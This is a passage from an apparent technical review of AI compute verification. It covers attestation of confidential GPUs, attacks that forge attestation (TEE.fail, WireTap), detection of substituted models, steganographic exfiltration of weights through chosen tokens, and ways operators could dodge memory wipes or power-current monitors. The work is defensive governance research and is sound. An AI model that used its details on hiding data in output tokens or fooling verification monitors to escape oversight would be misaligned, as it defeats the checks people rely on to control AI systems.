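*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for a harder case, in which anonymous owners rent out their machines. The system places the accelerator's report inside the processor's report, so that one signature covers both. It repeats the check about every 72 minutes, because a machine that was in order at startup may not stay that way. The broker ties each virtual machine to the internet address from which it first reported, which makes it harder for the owner to copy the encrypted disk and start it elsewhere.

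Before sending any patient records, the hospital can make the same check and then open an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine. This keeps the operator from reading the records, but a matching hash does not show that the model owner's software deletes the prompts afterwards. The Trusted Computing Group therefore argues that a hash is meaningful only when tied to an audit or to published software that outsiders can inspect.

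### What the check assumes

The check is reliable only if the makers built the chips honestly, the signing keys have stayed secret, the reference values are right, and no skilled attacker can reach the machine. The company that made a chip often also helps decide whether the chip's report is valid. Patidar and colleagues send the processor's report to an online service run by Intel, and Nvidia's architecture uses one run by Nvidia.

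Wrong reference values can cause attestation to reject genuine hardware as well as accept compromised hardware. Nvidia permanently switched off faulty memory channels on some of its Hopper accelerators so that customers could keep using the accelerators. This changed the measurements, and genuine accelerators failed attestation with certain driver versions. Nvidia stresses that such failures are not a security flaw, but they are still expensive. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad signal can lead to hardware worth millions being wrongly condemned. An operator that has had a few false alarms will probably press for a more lenient policy.

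The opposite mistake is to measure too little. If a setting can change what the software does but is not measured, an attacker can change it and still get a report that shows nothing wrong. The security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized this mistake in its audit of the design of WhatsApp's private AI service, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a post written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Measurements at launch also miss later changes, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the running operating system can replace programs without altering the launch record.

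### The cost in speed

Two teams published measurements on Nvidia's current Blackwell accelerators in 2026. Both teams work for vendors of confidential computing, so they have an interest in reporting low figures, but both also report high ones.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the speed of the same models on the same server of eight B200 accelerators with confidential computing on and off. Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3 percent of its speed, and training on all eight accelerators lost 10 to 13 percent. Standard software with unsuitable settings lost 30 to 40 percent. If the operator in the example needed 500 servers without confidential computing, it would have to buy about 15 more to make up for a 3 percent loss, and more than 200 more for a 30 percent loss.

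*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found larger losses of 13 to 27 percent on the faster B300, mostly with default settings. In one test, a server produced 4,522 tokens per second without protection and 3,550 with it. Changing one scheduling option raised the protected rate to 4,104, which recovered 57 percent of the loss but left the server about 9 percent slower than without protection. A service with light traffic lost only 1.1 percent because its accelerators were not working at full speed.

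Both papers attribute the slowdown to the encryption and extra handling needed for everything that passes between the processor and an accelerator. The accelerators themselves calculate at practically full speed in protected mode. Asad and Grunseid measured 15.7 microseconds to send the accelerator one command, compared with 3.45 without protection. Software that sends 181 separate commands for each step took 2.41 times as long with protection on. When they bundled the commands into one, it took 1.04 times as long. Large transfers are also slower. In Yin and Wang's tests, a model with 120 billion parameters took 287 seconds to load, which they cut to 8.4 seconds by rewriting the loading program.

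These figures are sensitive to the setup. One of Asad and Grunseid's early runs showed a performance loss of 16 percent instead of the true 2 percent because they had not restarted the machine first. Yin and Wang ran most of their tests only once, on hardware they have since returned. They also warn that the relative slowdown grows as accelerators get faster, because the link to the processor does not speed up as much. The same software lost about 10 percent on a smaller Blackwell card and about 26 percent on the B300. Still, the slowdown no longer seems a strong reason to refuse confidential computing for inference. Neither team tested whether the protection works, and Asad and Grunseid explicitly assume that it does.

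### Many accelerators working together

Confidential computing can now span several accelerators within a single server. Older papers often note that it could not, which would rule out the largest models. Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* lists the combinations that the first general release, of May 2026, supports. On the older H100 and H200, one virtual machine can use all the accelerators in a server, assuming the links between them are private to that tenant. The newer B200 can also encrypt those links, the step to which Asad and Grunseid attributed the overhead of protected training. Research use is free, but production use needs a license.

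In this release, a virtual machine that uses more than one accelerator must have all the accelerators in its server. The operator can therefore share a server between model owners who need only one accelerator each, but not between owners who each need several. Yin and Wang showed that the B300, which is not on Nvidia's list, also allows sharing between owners who each need several. In their test, two protected tenants ran on the same server with two accelerators each, and neither tenant's accelerators were visible to the other. Data moved between a tenant's two accelerators at 510 gigabytes per second, far faster than the link to the processor allows.

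However, the operator runs the software that configures the switches between the accelerators. A tenant can check that its own accelerators are genuine and the links are healthy, but it cannot yet check which switch software set up its share of the server or where its traffic can go. Encryption should keep misrouted data unreadable, but the model owner would still depend on the distrusted operator's software for part of its isolation.

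Neither team measured traffic between servers, which Asad and Grunseid consider structurally harder to protect. These tests therefore fall far short of covering a training run on thousands of accelerators, such as the one the rival government suspects.

### Attacks on memory modules

A server keeps most of its working data on memory modules that plug into slots beside the processor. Intel's SGX protects this data for a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect it for whole virtual machines. All three encrypt what they write to the modules. But *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so someone who watches the encrypted traffic can recognize repetitions.

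In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that exploit this with an *interposer*, a small device between a memory module and its slot. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* credits the first, Battering RAM, to a group from universities including Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham, and SecurityWeek puts the price of the interposer at $50. Another group published WireTap. According to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, WireTap took less than 45 minutes to obtain a signing key, and forged reports then passed Intel's own checking software. The same group extended the work to newer DDR5 memory in an attack called TEE.fail. Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

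| Attack | Products affected | What failed | Equipment cost | Makers' replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Secrecy and integrity of protected data | $50 | Both call physical attacks out of scope; AMD plans no fix; Intel points to an encryption feature in some Xeon processors |
| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon with DDR4 memory | Attestation | Under $1,000 | Intel: out of scope |
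| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5; all with DDR5 memory | Attestation on Intel, secret keys inside AMD virtual machines, and the combined check with Nvidia accelerators | Under $1,000 | Intel: still out of scope; AMD plans no fix |

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) matters most for AI. The researchers extracted the key that signs Intel's attestation reports from a machine whose status was fully trusted and up to date. With that key they could sign a report for any software, including software on a machine with no protection. They then presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own, which did not require breaking Nvidia's chip. This let them run AI workloads without protection while passing both Intel's and Nvidia's checks.

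In the running example, the model owner's broker would receive a flawless report and release the decryption key to a machine whose memory the operator can read. Checking all 500 servers every day would not reveal the attack. The equipment would cost the operator less than $1,000, compared with the $30,000 that Baker and colleagues assume for a single accelerator. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, and Chuang and colleagues set out to show that hobbyists could carry out the attack with secondhand parts.

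Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker must also control the operating system kernel. This is a serious obstacle for someone with only physical access, such as a burglar or a cleaner, but an operator already controls both the kernel and the building.

The accelerator's own memory is less exposed. In a chip like the B200, it sits in the same package as the processor cores, so there is no slot where someone could insert a device. The two performance papers disagree on whether this memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid say it is, while Yin and Wang say it is unencrypted and guarded by access controls. If Yin and Wang are right, a laboratory that opened the package without destroying it might be able to read the weights directly.

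### Attacks through software

Some attacks do not require physical access. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that a malicious cloud host could use an attack called Fabricked to silently read the memory of a protected virtual machine on AMD hardware and forge attestation reports. The attack starts from the motherboard's firmware, which AMD treats as untrusted in its threat model because cloud providers control it. AMD's technology is therefore supposed to prevent this attack, unlike the interposer attacks.

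*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software-only attack, on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The attack extracts the secret that these processors use to derive their attestation keys. The secret is permanently stored in the chip's fuses, so no update can replace it once someone has copied it.

These results affect the hardware in the reference architecture. Nvidia supports two AMD generations there, including Milan, and two Intel generations, both of which Intel lists in its notice on TEE.fail. Not every installation is insecure as a result, because firmware updates can close some of the routes and the TEE.fail attack needs someone at the machine. But following Nvidia's list doesn't ensure that a model owner avoids the processors that researchers have broken.

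Side channels leak less but are harder to close. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a tool that lets an operator trace which parts of its memory a protected Intel virtual machine uses, and AMD's *SNPeek* covers a comparable toolkit for AMD processors. AMD classes both as known behavior outside its threat model. It advises programmers to write code whose timing doesn't depend on secrets, and points to newer features such as Ciphertext Hiding, which stops a malicious host from watching a virtual machine's encrypted memory. Chuang and colleagues got around that feature by watching the memory modules. The size and timing of the hospital's requests may also reveal something, even if the operator never reads them.

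### The gap between the promise and the use

The makers had openly excluded physical attacks in their documents before the researchers began. A maker may still fix an attack it has excluded. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns another attack that requires physical access, and AMD released firmware fixes for it in December 2025 although it considered the attack out of scope. The interposer attacks, however, exploit a weakness in the circuits that encrypt memory, and Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot correct these circuits through an update.

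The exclusion suits the customers for whom the makers designed these products. A bank that rents machines from a large cloud company mainly fears hackers, other tenants and rogue administrators without physical access to the machines. It worries less about physical tampering because the cloud company has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose. In a mixed-trust environment, the party with physical access to the hardware may be the one the model owner wants to keep out.

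Nvidia's documentation recommends the architecture for placing proprietary weights on customers' own sites and promises "absolute IP protection from the host". Further down the same page, it states that confidential computing "considers most physical attacks out of scope" and that the machines should be in physically secure data centers. The promise is compatible with this exclusion only if "the host" means the operator's software and not its staff. A model owner who reads only the promise would misjudge the risk in the running example.

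Some affected companies reply that the attacks are impractical. Secret Network, one of the services that Chuang and colleagues broke into, calls physical access "effectively impossible in a data center" because certified cloud providers control and monitor entry. SecurityWeek reports, however, that the Battering RAM team considers rogue cloud employees, data center technicians and law enforcement plausible attackers, along with anyone who can tamper with memory modules during manufacture or shipping. Secret Network's argument is fair for outside thieves, but it doesn't hold if the host government orders the operator to let a technician in.

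### Proposed remedies

The makers' own answer is to guard the room, which works if someone other than the operator does the guarding. The model owner could rent a locked cage inside the foreign data center, hire its own guards, install cameras, and inspect each server's memory slots on arrival. This would make it much harder to install an interposer unnoticed. It would also defeat much of the purpose of confidential computing, which was to spare the model owner from having to control the site.

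A second approach is proof of location. Secret Network, Phala and other companies formed the Proof of Cloud consortium after TEE.fail. Its members check where one another's servers came from and attest that the servers are in guarded data centers. The paper *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure users of this for confidential virtual machines. Because these attacks require someone to install a device on the machine, *TEE Anchor* proposes that organizations endorse machines, whichever manufacturer's protection they use. A stricter version accepts only particular processors on an approved list.

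Such lists work well against the most common abuse, in which an attacker buys a server, extracts its key at home and uses it to join a network under false pretenses. They work less well in the running example, because the operator's servers are on the list and are where they should be. The value of the endorsement then depends on which organization issues it. A certificate from the operator would add nothing, but one from a company that the model owner chose and that controls access to the hall would add a good deal.

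New memory protection would address the cause of this kind of attack. Intel's older SGX for personal computers resisted it by encrypting the same data differently each time. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel dropped this method for servers when it raised the supported memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is not realistic as of 2026.

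*SecDDR* (2022), an earlier proposal, gives each memory module its own secret key and has the processor check the module's identity. The module adds codes that reveal whether anyone has altered data in transit. This would hinder attacks that interfere with memory traffic, as Battering RAM does. Integrity codes alone would not stop an attacker who only watches the traffic, as in TEE.fail, because that attacker alters nothing. With this design, the model owner would also have to trust the memory manufacturer.

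The remaining proposal is to require several independent roots of trust, so that a forger would need keys from more than one maker. TEE.fail showed that combining an Intel processor with an Nvidia accelerator did not achieve this in practice, because a forger could use a genuine Nvidia report from elsewhere. Placing the accelerator's report inside the processor's, as Patidar and colleagues do, doesn't solve this on its own, because a forger with the processor's key can sign a report with any accelerator report inside it. The accelerator would have to confirm, under its own key, which processor it is attached to, and the verifier would have to know from another source that the two belong together.

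Independence can also decrease over time. The Trusted Computing Group sees a benefit in the chip maker and the cloud operator being separate companies, because they are then less likely to collude. But cloud companies increasingly design their own chips. If the operator in the example did so, its signed attestation reports would again be its own claims about itself.

### Chips that outsiders cannot audit

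Gloria Z argues that the biggest problem would remain even if the makers repaired every flaw described so far, because outsiders cannot audit the hardware. Anyone can read published software, rebuild it and compare the hashes, but nobody outside the company can do this for a chip, because the design is secret and the factory is closed. An auditor with access to the factory would help, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditor.

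Intel, AMD and Nvidia certify the keys in their chips. Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds a chip's key, or can get a false one certified, can produce valid reports about any software without possessing the chip. A government could order a chip maker in its country to do so. The model owner in the running example may accept this risk, since it and the chip maker are both American. The rival government would have no reason to accept it, because it could not tell a forged report from a true one, and the company signing the reports about a foreign data center would be under the jurisdiction of a third government with its own interests.

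Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish the designs of small security components so that outsiders can examine them, and some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Ansari notes that the flexHEG proposals recommend OpenTitan and Caliptra for the guarantee processor. Gloria Z also mentions *physically unclonable functions*, which derive a chip's identity from tiny random variations in its manufacture, so the maker does not have to generate the chip's key and could not keep a copy. None of this lets outsiders inspect the factories, and an open design for a small component covers very little of an accelerator with tens of billions of transistors.

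Gloria Z is nevertheless hopeful, because companies that sell private AI services to consumers also need auditable hardware and will pay for it. This seems right for flaws that would embarrass a company in front of its customers. It is less clear that commercial demand will produce protection against a state working with a chip maker, since few customers ask for that.

Even a chip that everyone trusted would not settle the rival government's question about last March. An attestation report describes one virtual machine, so every report the verifier receives could be genuine while the operator runs a second one that never reports. In Gloria Z's example, a data center has 10,000 accelerators that each perform 10^15 operations per second. If 1 percent of this capacity is missing from the reports, the hidden part performs 10^17 operations per second. In about 116 days it completes 10^24 operations,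 the strict threshold for a training run in a treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed.

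## Experiments on checking which computation was run

A verifier that distrusts the chip maker cannot rely much on the chip's own report, but it can also examine the traces a computation leaves, such as output text, network traffic, memory contents and current draw. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether such traces can show that a machine ran the declared model on the declared input and nothing else. The evidence is much better for confirming that the declared computation ran than for ruling out others, and nearly all the evidence concerns inference on a handful of accelerators.

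### Why two honest machines disagree

Running the declared model again on the same input and comparing the answers rarely works as a check, because the same model can give different answers to the same input (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). *DiFR* cites an experiment in which a model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers to one prompt over 1,000 runs, although it always had to pick the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word).

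The cause is rounding. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and does the same after adding the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Accelerators add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software, the number of accelerators that share the model, and how many other requests the machine is handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

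The verifier therefore has to tolerate small differences. It runs the declared model on machines it trusts, in every configuration it considers acceptable, and records how far the results vary. It then sets a threshold that only a small share of honest runs exceed, say 1 percent. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but lets the operator deviate further without being detected. The operator could serve a compressed copy of the model and keep the savings, or choose among the tolerated answers in a pattern that carries secret data.

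### Detecting a substituted model

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares numbers inside the model, which hold more information than the text. For every 32 tokens, the operator takes the 128 largest values from the model's last layer, because rounding affects them less than small ones, and packs them into a 258-byte record. The verifier later runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the values. Computers store each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a string of digits. The text fails the check if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much.

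Ong and colleagues tested this on Nvidia's A100 and on the RTX 4090, a gaming card, generating 512 tokens for each of 400 prompts. Honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents across different ways of programming the model. At least 67 exponents differed when they secretly added a short instruction to praise tacos in every answer, and at least 125 differed when they swapped in another model. The method made no errors in these settings. Creating the record takes the operator 0.26 milliseconds per token.

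This perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after analyzing the errors in the same experiments. The cheats they tested were also fairly crude. Ong and colleagues concede that slight retraining of a model is much harder to catch, and that answers computed with 8-bit numbers differ only a little from those computed with the usual 16 bits. Karvonen and colleagues write that a single threshold for all models fails to detect such compression.

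A more basic problem is that the record shows only that the declared model processed the text. An operator could write the answer with a cheaper model, run the finished text through the declared model once, and submit a flawless record. This would still save money, because a model can process finished text three to five times as fast as it can write new text.

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by also checking how the model chose each token. Models choose partly at random. The software gives each possible token a score, adds random noise and picks the highest total. The noise comes from a *seed*, a starting number that determines the whole sequence, so if the operator and the verifier use the same seed, they should pick the same token almost every time. In the experiments they did so for more than 98 percent of tokens. When they differ, the method, called Token-DiFR, measures

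*gap = (score + noise of the verifier's token) − (score + noise of the operator's token).*

Suppose the hospital asks for a summary of a patient's record, and the verifier's totals are 5.35 for "stable" and 5.30 for "steady". If the operator's machine wrote "steady", the gap is 0.05, which rounding could easily cause. A gap of 2 would be suspicious. A single token is weak evidence, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens.

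Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on A100 and H200 accelerators. For each model, they collected about a million tokens from each of nine configurations. Five were honest, with different chips and software, and four contained one deliberate fault each. The researchers detected weights compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or about 200 words. Compressing only the cache, which holds the model's working memory of the conversation, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Both results allow a false alarm rate of 1 percent, so an audit of 3,000 honest samples would produce about 30 false alarms. A treaty would therefore need a stricter threshold and more tokens per check.

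Differences between chips made the test less accurate for the largest model. When the honest baseline included both the A100 and the H200, the basic version of the test could no longer reliably detect a slight increase in randomness, and it missed a simulated fault that affected 1 percent of tokens. Karvonen and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by giving more weight to rare large gaps. They also had to leave one honest software package out of the baseline for this model. Its rounding differences were about as large as the effect of compressing the cache, so a verifier that accepted the package would also have to accept the compression.

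The experiments included one deliberate evasion. A simpler check than Token-DiFR measures how unlikely the text is on average under the declared model. An operator running a compressed model can adjust the randomness of its answers until that average looks right, which made the simpler check little better than guessing. Token-DiFR still detected the compression. Customers can already check open models by requesting answers without randomness, which requires no shared seed, but a dishonest operator could run the full model for those requests and cheat on the rest.

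A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values, as TOPLOC does. It needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. Detecting the compressed cache in the largest model with near-perfect accuracy required the operator to send 0.375 bytes per token when both sides used the H200, but 30 bytes per token when the operator used the A100 and the verifier used the H200.

In Cankaya's design, three clusters from separate supply chains rerun the same work. Using different hardware makes a shared back door less likely, but it also requires a wider tolerance for differences between their results, which a cheat can exploit. The problem may be manageable, since large substitutions remained easy to detect.

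Recomputation takes little computing if the verifier checks only a sample. Rechecking 1 percent of all answers would take roughly 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the computing that produced them. But the verifier needs the model's weights, so the model owner in the running example could use the method to check the foreign operator, whereas the hospital could not unless the model were open. Customers have some reason to want such checks. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some reached only 61 to 72 percent similarity to a reference version on a coarse measure.

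None of these experiments reran a training job, so they provide little direct evidence about last March's training run. They also did not cover *speculative decoding*, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one checks them.

### Data hidden in the answers

The tolerance matters even more if an intruder wants to smuggle out the weights. An intruder who controls the server can hide data in ordinary answers by choosing between tokens that are about equally plausible, for example "stable" for a 0 and "steady" for a 1. Someone who only reads the answers would not notice this technique, which is called *steganography*.

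Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, apply recomputation with shared seeds to this threat. The seed fixes almost every token the server outputs, so an intruder can hide data only in near-ties, where rounding might have changed the token. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives the result for a model with 30 billion parameters. At a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, less than 0.5 percent of the theoretical capacity for hidden data remained. That capacity is about 17 bits per token, so roughly 0.1 bits per token remained.

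How much a leak of 0.1 bits per token matters depends on the size of the cluster. With 4,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, a thief who controlled every answer could steal a one-terabyte model in about 116 days, compared with 16 hours without the check. For 200,000 accelerators at the same speed, the Oxford paper calculates a leak of 40 megabits per second even with the check, enough to take the model in under three days. These are worst cases, since few clusters run at full capacity and an intruder may not control all the answers, but a verifier of a very large cluster still can't rely on this method alone.

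The best remedy would be to eliminate the rounding differences. Deterministic software always adds numbers in the same order. The Oxford paper cites the release of such software with DeepSeek's V4 model in April 2026 as evidence that a production system can use it with little loss of speed. The verifier must still rerun the work on the same type of chip or simulate that chip exactly in software, and simulations exist so far only for individual calculating units. The Oxford paper proposes controlling what the verifier's chip can send and receive, so that the verifier can use the operator's type of chip without having to trust its maker.

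False alarms accumulate when a verifier checks continuously. If each test has a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 and the verifier runs one test every second, an honest operator will trigger about nine alarms a day. *Anytime-valid* statistical tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the verifier looks at the data. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) applies such tests to detecting the theft of model weights.

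### Fingerprinting all the traffic of a cluster

Recomputation can check only the answers that the verifier knows about. To address this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, April 2026) specifies a "Secure Gateway Device" that would record everything entering or leaving a data center. The device would sit just behind the point where the data center decrypts incoming traffic.

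Besides hashing the contents of each packet, the device would remove places where the operator could hide data. The sender can partly choose header fields such as port numbers and starting sequence numbers, so the device would overwrite these fields with random values. If either side generated those values alone, it could hide a message in them, so each side would first commit to a number, then both would reveal their numbers and the device would combine them. The device would also hold packets briefly and release them on a fixed schedule, because the operator could otherwise signal through their timing.

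Nobody has built this device. Cankaya and four co-authors wrote a simulation in Python that processed about 39 megabits per second. A single link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. The higher speeds in the paper come from other people's equipment. In 2020, researchers used programmable network switches to clean packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, and a single server in a Google system handled 37 gigabits per second of ordinary traffic. The earlier header-cleaning devices each had one owner who trusted them, so they did not have to satisfy two governments that distrust each other.

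Cankaya and co-authors expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. This seems plausible for a one-server prototype, since the parts are on the market. Building it would not settle the harder question of whether specialists could get data past it.

They also estimated how much hidden data could get past a finished device. By varying the number of packets in each ten-millisecond interval, an operator could send about 1,900 bits per second over one link. Changing the order of packets from different connections could carry much more. Fixing the number and order of packets would remove most of both channels. An operator could also fake hardware failures and encode a message in where the answers broke off, but at normal failure rates for 200,000 accelerators this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day. All these channels are much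 smaller than the 40 megabits per second in the answers themselves, so better recomputation would probably improve the system more than a better gateway.

### Memory wipes

An operator could also run a secret job inside the monitored boundary and keep the results there. A *memory wipe* makes this harder. The verifier has the operator fill all of a machine's memory with data that the verifier can check. If the check passes, the memory holds nothing else, so any secret model or half-finished training run is lost unless the operator first got a copy past the network taps.

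Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, has tried this out. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes a procedure that works as follows:

1. The verifier sends a short random seed.
2. The machine computes a long series of values from it and writes them to memory. Each value is a hash that depends on earlier ones, so the machine can't produce a late value without computing those before it.
3. The verifier asks for the values at random locations.
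4. The machine must answer within a strict time limit, which is long enough to read a value from memory but too short to compute it again.

The seed avoids a network bottleneck, because filling the 500 terabytes in a rack would take two to three hours over a fast link if the verifier sent the data itself.

The time limit is crucial because a cheating operator could store a secret model in place of the values and recompute them when asked. Amodo's server processor could compute 40.9 million hashes per second, or 40,900 in the one millisecond allowed. The procedure therefore uses only values that take at least 65,536 hashes to recompute, about 1.6 times as many as the processor could compute in that time. An operator with a hidden machine twice as fast might still pass the test while keeping the secret model, so the verifier would also have to search for hidden machines. Amodo considers one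 millisecond a generous limit, and a shorter one would widen the margin.

In the first complete demonstration, Amodo overwrote more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer, and all of an attached disk. Amodo then measured hashing speeds on a server with H200 accelerators. A straightforward version of the procedure would have taken about 61 hours to fill 130 gigabytes, because most of the values serve only to make others hard to recompute. Dividing the memory into small sections that the machine fills in parallel made the procedure far faster. Amodo estimates that it would take 43 minutes on one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, not counting disks.

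Disks are much slower to wipe than working memory. Amodo's one-terabyte disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 160, so filling it took an hour and 35 minutes. The 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 tray could take more than 24 hours. If a verifier demanded weekly wipes, wiping only the working memory would take up about 0.4 percent of the operator's computing time, but wiping the disks too would take up about 14 percent. Amodo is considering wiping disks in parallel or keeping them apart from the accelerators.

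All the machines also have to be full at the same moment, or the operator could move the secret data from one to the next. Some memory always remains unwiped, because the wiping program needs memory to run. Amodo expects to keep this below one gibibyte. That is enough for a small model of about a billion parameters, which few agreements would forbid, but also for a great many encryption keys. Amodo has not yet found a way to wipe the memory in network switches.

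*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) also examines whether a verifier can confirm that data are in an accelerator's memory without trusting the accelerator's firmware. Neither approach can show what a machine did before the test.

### Recognizing training from electric current

A verifier could measure the electric current a machine draws to find out what it is doing now. Two jobs that use the same total power can still differ in how their current fluctuates, which it does many times a second. Training repeats a cycle of computing and updating the weights, so its current fluctuates differently from that of inference.

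*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) summarizes two earlier studies that trained classifiers on examples of AI training and other work to tell them apart. Gargiulo and Kulp measured an accelerator's current and reached 97 percent accuracy on types of model the classifier had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 percent across nine types of accelerator, but they used readings from the chip itself, which an operator might falsify. Both classifiers did worse against an operator who diluted a light form of retraining with other work. Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to 43 percent, and Gargiulo and Kulp's fell to between 48 and 88 percent. A second test for individual weight updates brought Gargiulo and Kulp's rate back to at least 98 percent.

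Kimpson tested a method that needs no examples of cheating. The verifier records the current a machine draws while it does only permitted work, and later flags anything that looks different. Kimpson clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 accelerator and recorded 23.4 hours of current while it was idle, ran inference or trained a small model with 168 million parameters. He then tried to hide the training in five ways, including alternating it with inference, running both at once, and varying the timing of the training steps.

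The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second intervals that contained hidden training. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, some only five seconds long, among normal requests. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If that rate held for each of the 4,000 accelerators in the running example, the verifier would face about 450 false alarms an hour. One false alarm is not enough to estimate the rate, but the calculation shows that a method can work very well on one accelerator and still need a better rule for a whole cluster.

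The weak point is the initial recording, which the verifier makes on the operator's hardware. If the recording leaves out a kind of permitted work, the monitor usually raises an alarm whenever that work occurs, so both sides notice the mistake. A corrupted recording is more dangerous. Kimpson included 90 seconds of training in the roughly 28 minutes of recording that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed all the training that ran at full speed alongside inference, and it raised no alarm on permitted work. Testing the monitor with ordinary, undisguised training did not expose the problem, because it still caught more than 99 percent of that training.

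A verifier should therefore control the recording closely, for instance by recomputing every answer the machine gives while it is being recorded. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the hidden training to fool this monitor, which a state would surely try to do. The results also come from one accelerator and a tiny model, so they don't show how the method would perform when thousands of accelerators work on one large model. No comparable test on network traffic seems to have appeared, although the large updates that accelerators exchange during training should also form a pattern.

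### Cryptographic proofs and their cost

Zero-knowledge proofs replace the tolerance with exact rules, but they require a huge amount of computing. Karvonen and colleagues cite ZKTorch, which takes about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters. They also cite zkLLM, the source of the 803-second proof mentioned earlier, which needs another 986 seconds to prepare a commitment.

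Ong and colleagues multiply the zkLLM figures by 2,000 and conclude that a 2,000-token answer would take 23 days to prove and another 18 days to validate. Karvonen and colleagues repeat the totals but attribute the 18 days to proving. The estimate is probably far too high under either reading. If the 23 days are for committing to the weights, the operator has to do this only once, which takes 16 minutes. A single pass can also process a whole finished answer, as in recomputation, so one proof might be enough for all 2,000 tokens. Even then, checking one answer would take over 13 minutes of computing, compared with 81 milliseconds for TOPLOC.

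According to Ong and colleagues, zkLLM would also reject every honest result computed on hardware that rounds differently, because its proofs are exact and can't reproduce an accelerator's rounding. An operator could avoid this by running a whole-number version of the model for everyone, but that would slow the service and could reduce its quality. For now, proofs look practical only for small models or a very small sample of requests.

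### How the methods compare

| Method | Claim checked | What the verifier still has to trust | Errors found | Overhead | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | The declared model processed this text | Its own copy of the model and its own machine | None in the settings tested | 8 bytes and 0.26 ms per token | Model with 70 billion parameters |
| Token-DiFR | The declared model wrote this text with the declared settings | Its own copy of the model and its own machine | Almost none for large changes; misses some small ones across chip types | None for the operator; a fast rerun for the verifier | Model with 30 billion parameters |
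| Traffic fingerprinting | The operator can account for all recorded traffic | Guards and shielding around the building | Not measured | Storage of the traffic and a short delay | Simulation at 39 megabits per second |
| Memory wipe | The memory holds nothing else at this moment | The operator has no faster machine hidden nearby | Not measured | About 43 minutes per GB200 tray, over 24 hours with disks (estimates) | Complete wipe of a Raspberry Pi 5 |
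| Supply current | The machine does only permitted kinds of work | Its own probe and an uncorrupted first recording | No hidden episode missed out of 188; one false alarm in 8.8 hours | A probe, and access to the hardware for the recording | One H200 |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The calculation followed the exact rules | The mathematics and the proof software | Rejects honest results that round differently | 803 seconds per pass | Model with 13 billion parameters |

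Recomputation is the most mature of these methods for inference. Its developers have tested it on several types of chip and on released models with up to 70 billion parameters, with little overhead for the operator. The methods for checking that nothing else was run depend more on conditions outside the experiment, such as guards, complete wiring plans and an honest start. Combining them would help, since a secret job would have to get past the taps, survive the wipes and match the electrical current drawn by permitted work. The combination would still miss a hidden machine that has no tap or probe and is never wiped.

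Amodo is building a pilot that will combine two of the methods, network taps and DiFR, on a rack of H200 accelerators, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The test will be much larger than one on a single chip, but a rack is still a small fraction of a data center.

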